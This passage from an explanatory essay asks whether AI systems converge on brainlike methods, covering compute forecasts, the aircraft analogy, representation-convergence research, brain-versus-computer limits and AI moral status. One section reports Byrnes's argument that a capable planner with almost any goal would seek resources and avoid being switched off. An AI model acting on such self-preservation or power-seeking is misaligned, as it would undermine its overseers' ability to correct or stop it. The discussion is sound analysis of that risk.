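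Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that he didn't read Cotra's report as claiming that AI would work like a brain. He treated its estimate more as a loose upper limit, because if known methods would work given enough computing, a cleverer method that needs less could only bring the date forward. Cotra had also allowed for better algorithms, and her range of possibilities covered seventeen powers of ten.

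The comparison with watts is also a little unfair. Giving a computer more electricity doesn't make its programs smarter, but neural networks have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them with more computing power. Computing power is therefore a sensible basis for forecasts, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much is needed.

Yudkowsky's objection still greatly weakens the case for the particular dates. An upper limit depends on the assumption that known methods will work with that much computing, and Moravec's robots show how that assumption can fail. Only the evolutionary figure comes close to a guarantee, since evolution did produce people, but at 10^41 operations it is 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. The limit Karnofsky wanted has to come from the figures in between, which rest as much on guesses about how networks learn as on knowledge of the brain.

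## Reasons to expect AI to converge on the brain or to move away from it

Yudkowsky's complaint that a brain and an AI may use computing in quite different ways is a version of an older argument about aircraft, which the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford set out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). For centuries, people tried to build machines that flew like birds, with flapping wings and sometimes a beak. Around 1900 somebody patented a flying suit with feathers. Imitation made sense while nobody knew how birds flew, because copying everything was one way to find out which parts mattered. But progress came when the Wright brothers gave up imitation, separated the problems of lift, steering and engine power, and solved each by whatever means worked.

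A bird's wing is so complex and flexible that nobody got the idea of the airfoil from it. Engineers found that shape by experimenting with artificial wings, and could then recognise it in a gull's. The lift from a wing of a given shape grows with its area and with the square of its speed, whether or not it has feathers. An airliner's wing carries roughly 100 times as much weight per square metre as a gull's, so the airliner has to fly about ten times as fast.

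Hayes and Ford conclude that AI researchers should stop trying to imitate people. They think a truly humanlike program would be nearly useless, since there is no shortage of human minds. They would rather have "useful idiot savants" that mow the lawn or prepare a tax return.

Birds and airliners are made of different parts, but their wings hold them up by the same principle. Early aircraft also resembled birds in how they balanced. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers balanced their own aircraft by twisting its wings. The analogy with flight is therefore a good argument that AI will differ from the brain in physical structure, but a poor argument that it will differ in method.

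Two solutions also tend to share more when the task is more demanding, because fewer designs work. Balloons carried people in 1783 without any wings. But carrying 300 people across the Atlantic in seven hours rules out balloons, and almost all the remaining options have wings.

Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, restates the analogy but warns that it may mislead, because the laws of flight are well understood while intelligence involves goals, values and context. An engineer can calculate that an aircraft doesn't need feathers, but nobody can yet calculate whether an AI needs some equivalent of neuromodulators or sleep.

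### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who had led the comparison of image recognisers with monkey neurons, made a general argument for convergence in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second, so the harder task has no more solutions than the easier one, and usually fewer. Almost any network can learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Monkeys and people also recognise objects in real scenes, so a network that can do this is more likely to do it the way they do.

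The unit that learns to add is a small example of this effect. Many pairs of weights turn 3 and 4 into 7, but only 1 and 1 also turn 5 and 2 into 7, so any two units that learn both sums end up with the same weights. The harder task leaves only one solution for units of this type, but other machines can still solve it differently. A pocket calculator, for example, does both sums using digits and carrying.

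Cao and Yamins accept this limit. They expect a network and a brain to reach different solutions if evolution used a completely different class of mechanism, or if the animal wasn't really solving the network's task. They also allow that, by accident of history, a species may be stuck with one brain structure when several others would have worked as well. In that case, there is no reason to expect a machine to share it.

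*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the argument into a set of theorems. If two networks do the same sufficiently hard task with no redundant units, and their final layers match after a linear conversion, then, with rare exceptions, the units in their earlier layers must match one for one, up to a change of scale.

The proof for the most common type of unit relies on kinks, the points where a unit's output starts to rise from zero. Suppose a light gets steadily brighter, and a unit in one network starts to rise when the brightness reaches 3, while the corresponding unit in the other network starts to rise at 5. No later weighting can move the first kink from 3 to 5, so if the kinks matter to the task, the next layers will differ too. Two layers can therefore match only if the kinks in the layers before them match, and the argument can be repeated backwards through the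 network.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" if both are minimal in this sense. They say nobody has established that brains are minimal, though they suspect that the need to save energy favours it. One reason to doubt it is that neurons die throughout life, so a brain that kept only one copy of everything would be fragile. The theorems are also about standard artificial units, whereas neurons send spikes.

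The requirement that the AI and the brain perform the same task is also hard to meet. Scoring highly on ImageNet is difficult, but it isn't the task a monkey's visual system performs, which is probably why the most accurate image recognisers stopped becoming better models of the monkey's visual cortex.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that even networks of the same type, trained on the same task, can reach the same training score with different representations, dynamics and connections. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the same research found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. This is roughly what one would expect from the aircraft analogy, with methods more alike than structures.

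### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer what that world is like from either.

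They prove that this would happen in an idealised world. Some learning methods represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose 10% of scenes contain a dog, 5% contain a lead, and 4% contain both. If dogs and leads were unrelated, only 0.5% of scenes would contain both, so they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is the natural logarithm of this ratio, or about 2.1. If every scene has both a complete photograph and a complete description, a network can learn this number equally well from the photographs or the descriptions.

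A study of colours provides some support outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues used how often colours occur near each other in photographs to estimate how similar they are, and compared these estimates with the similarities that language models had learned from text. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, as Cao and Yamins argue, a network that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to do them all. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions. Brains have to find structure in the same world, so on this view they should arrive at something similar.

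Real descriptions leave things out, though. Huh and colleagues note that a caption can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, nor can a photograph convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions made language models match vision networks better. They also expect their argument to fail for systems with one narrow job, because these can take shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

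Their main test compared networks that process photographs with language models that process the captions. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many were the same. More capable language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours among the 1,024 items.

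### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which size alone can raise similarity scores between networks. Larger networks have more numbers in each layer, which inflates some measures even when two networks have nothing in common. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, having more pairs raises the reported score by chance.

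To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions to break their match with the photographs, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that nearly all the shuffled scores fell below. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

The correction removed much of the apparent convergence. With centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 with the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable networks increasingly place a wolf among a dog's nearest neighbours, but they don't converge on how far either animal is from a teapot. The comparison of more than 600 networks with human brains also used centred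 kernel alignment, so size may have inflated its results too.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision network and a language model remain much less alike than two networks of the same kind. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with each other and found the reverse of Gröger's pattern, with strong agreement overall and weaker agreement about neighbours. The two results don't contradict each other, since they compare different things, but "convergence" evidently covers more than one phenomenon.

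*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. Untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the shared transformer design. The lower score after training doesn't rule out convergence on meaning, because untrained networks may match mostly on trivial things such as word position, as untrained GPT2-XL did when researchers compared it with the brain.

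There is also a philosophical objection that two networks might match on measures based on correlation without representing the same thing. Suppose a pattern of activity in a network occurs whenever a picture shows a fox, and also when it shows a reddish dog at dusk. The pattern could represent foxes, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "fox or reddish dog at dusk" and never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't tell these apart, and suggests looking at what a system does with the representation.

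López-Cardona and colleagues say the hypothesis implies that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle both images and text should all match brain recordings better. The first prediction has not held up well. Researchers disagree about whether larger language models match the brain better, and in vision models the benefit of size levels off.

### Learning from what people write

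Language models could resemble people simply because they learn by predicting what people write. For example, many people accept the argument "all birds lay eggs, penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds" because its conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that language models are swayed by content in similar ways. A transformer can learn this habit from human writing without having brainlike parts.

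Imitation of this kind should produce humanlike behaviour mainly where people have written a lot, and further training can make the behaviour less humanlike. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In a 2016 match, it made a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. Training with rewards might similarly lead a language model away from human ways of solving problems, since the reward usually depends on the answer rather than the method.

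Huh and colleagues admit that AI could also become more humanlike because researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Brains and computers have different limits

Cao and Yamins list differences in materials, energy supply, genes and development as reasons evolution and engineers might reach different solutions. Banerjee adds the brain's slow neurons and limited memory, and asks why a machine without these limits should keep the habits they cause.

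| | Human brain | Large AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one H100 chip, and often thousands of chips |
| Speed | At most a few hundred spikes a second from most neurons | Over a billion steps a second on each chip |
| Space | About 1.3 litres, inside a skull | A building |
| Inherited information | A genome of about 750 megabytes | As much as the developers want to copy |
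| Experience | One lifetime | Many copies learning at once |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, because brains and AI systems face some of the same limits. A brain's 20 watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, which is already a fifth of what many adults eat, so the body can't supply enough energy for most neurons to fire rapidly at once. Running a language model takes electricity, which costs money, and many developers now build models that use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, and they slow computation in a data centre, where chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips.

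The human genome is too small to specify each synapse in the brain, so it can only provide rules for growing and adjusting connections. It holds about 6 billion bits, and even one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses would take over 10,000 times as much information. A transformer's code is also short, and training sets its weights.

A much bigger difference is that AI can be copied. What a person has learned is lost at death unless they have passed it on, and language is a slow way to do that. Linguists have estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading a trillion 8-bit parameters aloud would take about 6,500 years. A computer can copy them exactly in minutes or hours.

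Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network train on different texts, and one copy's update would raise a certain weight by 0.04 while the other's would lower it by 0.02. The training program averages the changes and raises the weight by 0.01 in both copies, so each also learns from the text it didn't process. Two brains can't do this because they are wired differently, so a connection strength from one would be useless in the other. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build AlexNet, has argued since 2023 that this may make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

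Developers can therefore use learning methods that need thousands of times as many words as a child hears. They had little commercial pressure to find the child's method as long as more text and more chips were available. The differences in the table are a good reason to expect AI to keep learning in an un-brainlike way. They are a weaker reason to expect it to represent the world differently from the brain, because both learn from the same regularities in the world, such as dogs appearing with leads.

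### Many kinds of mind, and many services

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers should study the whole space of possible minds, of which human minds occupy a small part. He expected to find many separate differences between systems, rather than a single line between things that have minds and things that don't, or a smooth scale from one to the other. For example, one system can learn but not plan, and another can plan but can't reflect on its own plans.

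A large space of possibilities doesn't determine which ones engineers will reach, so AI won't necessarily end up far from people. An engineer who trains a network on human writing starts the search in an unusual part of that space. Sloman's idea is more useful as a warning against inferring one ability from another. A person who can discuss case law can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week, but a language model may be able to do the first without the second.

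In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single mind of any sort and described it as a growing collection of services. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together they could do everything a superhuman agent could, though none would have broad goals of its own. He thought people imagined a humanlike agent mainly because human minds were the only example of general intelligence they knew. His reasoning is close to Hayes and Ford's preference for idiot savants, and the history of factory robots and dishwashers supports it.

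Software has different economics from dishwashers, however, because a company can use copies of one general model for both translation and circuit design instead of paying to develop two. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that large language models were replacing separate systems for separate language tasks. Drexler was more accurate about how people use these models. Unlike a human worker, a copy can be started for one job and shut down afterwards. But developers also sell agents that pursue a goal through many steps, and customers evidently want them.

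### Whether more brainlike systems will replace language models

Some researchers accept that today's AI is unlike the brain and expect this to limit what it can do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks language models get most of their abilities from imitating people and will stall before they can replace people. He argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the human cortex uses a fairly simple and powerful learning method, and that somebody will eventually discover it. The resulting AI would build its own model of the world and use it to plan, and rewards would determine its goals.

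Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, proposes in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the cortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns. Each learns models of objects by tracking where the senses are in relation to them, using something like grid cells. As a finger moves around a coffee cup, columns receiving its input would learn what is at each position on the cup. The columns then identify the object by a kind of vote. Hawkins thinks that intelligent machines will have to learn through movement like this, and keep learning.

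Yann LeCun, whose network read postcodes in 1989, agrees only in part. He also thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2022 he proposed a system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and motivation. He borrowed this division of labour from animals, but he would build the modules from ordinary artificial networks and train them with backpropagation.

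LeCun argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of getting through 500 tokens is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. This assumes that mistakes are permanent, but models can correct them later in the same answer, and models that reason at length before answering often do.

Language models had not stalled by 2026. Yamins and Nayebi report that they had long suspected their result about matching layers but found the key steps only while exploring the problem with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro. The model identified the right definition of minimality for one type of unit, which they say they might otherwise have missed for some time, and suggested the proof of an important lemma. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. It is weaker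 evidence against Byrnes's full claim, because two experts chose the question, knew roughly what the answer should be and checked the proofs.

The critics' case is stronger for physical skills, at which robots such as the Kuavos still lag behind people. Hawkins and LeCun both emphasise learning how the physical world behaves, which AI systems can pick up only indirectly from text. But poor touch sensors and a shortage of recordings could also explain why the robots lag, so their performance isn't clear evidence that they need a more brainlike design.

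None of the three proposals has publicly produced a system that can compete with language models at general work. Their supporters can answer that neural networks were also unimpressive for decades before they had enough data and computing power. The prediction may also become hard to judge. If developers gradually add lasting memory and continual learning to transformers, the two sides will disagree about whether the result is a language model or the brainlike successor. Some brainlike functions may not need a new design, if Anthropic is right that a kind of workspace developed inside Claude.

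### Human psychology as a guide to AI

Knowing whether an AI works like a person could help predict what it will do. Banerjee thinks humanlike reasoning would make AI easier to understand and trust, and might help in giving it human goals. Hayes and Ford point out that comparing AI to people can also mislead them into worrying. They think people who fear superhuman AI assume it would have superhuman political ambition and be open to human temptations, though intelligence requires neither.

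Hawkins makes a similar argument from anatomy. He thinks intelligence comes from the cortex, while fear, greed and ambition come from older parts of the brain that engineers can leave out. Byrnes accepts much of the anatomy but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that compassion and the wish for approval also depend on the older parts, so an AI with only the cortex's learning method would lack those too. It would still need some goal, and a capable planner with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

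Byrnes's argument is stronger, because Hawkins's machine is safe only if nobody gives it ambitious goals, and people will want to. His argument also implies that a brainlike AI might behave less like a human than a language model does. Human psychology helps predict the behaviour of a model that learned from human text, at least in situations that people often write about, but it is a poor guide to a system that learned by the brain's method from rewards that no human ever had.

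### Likeness to brains and the possibility of suffering

People have no direct way to check whether a machine can suffer, so some philosophers argue from its resemblance to beings that can. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, noted that programs that learn from rewards have a lot in common with animal brains. For example, temporal-difference errors are similar to dopamine signals. He concluded that programs at the time had very small but nonzero moral importance, which could grow as they became more complex and more common.

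The dispute about dopamine weakens one of Tomasik's parallels, since the brain may not use that method. Even if it does, a signal that corrects predictions isn't the same as a feeling. The program in the juice example computes an error of −1 when no juice comes, but a spreadsheet with the same formula would too, and few people would worry about its welfare. Tomasik's view doesn't depend on this one resemblance, though. He thinks sentience may come in degrees, and that any system with some of the relevant functions might have a little.

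Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman also take the possibility seriously in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They hold that what a mind is made of doesn't matter in itself, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain could be conscious. An emulation is the easiest case to judge because it would share the brain's method and representations as well as its behaviour. A language model is much harder to judge. It may output "I am in pain" because it was trained on text in which people write such things, so the sentence is weaker evidence of pain than it would be from a person.

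Being unlike a brain wouldn't settle the matter either. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argued that digital minds might have experiences more intense than any human's, since evolution would not have set their limits. Digital minds could also be extremely numerous, because a company could run a million copies of the same one. Even if each copy suffered only slightly, the total suffering could be large.
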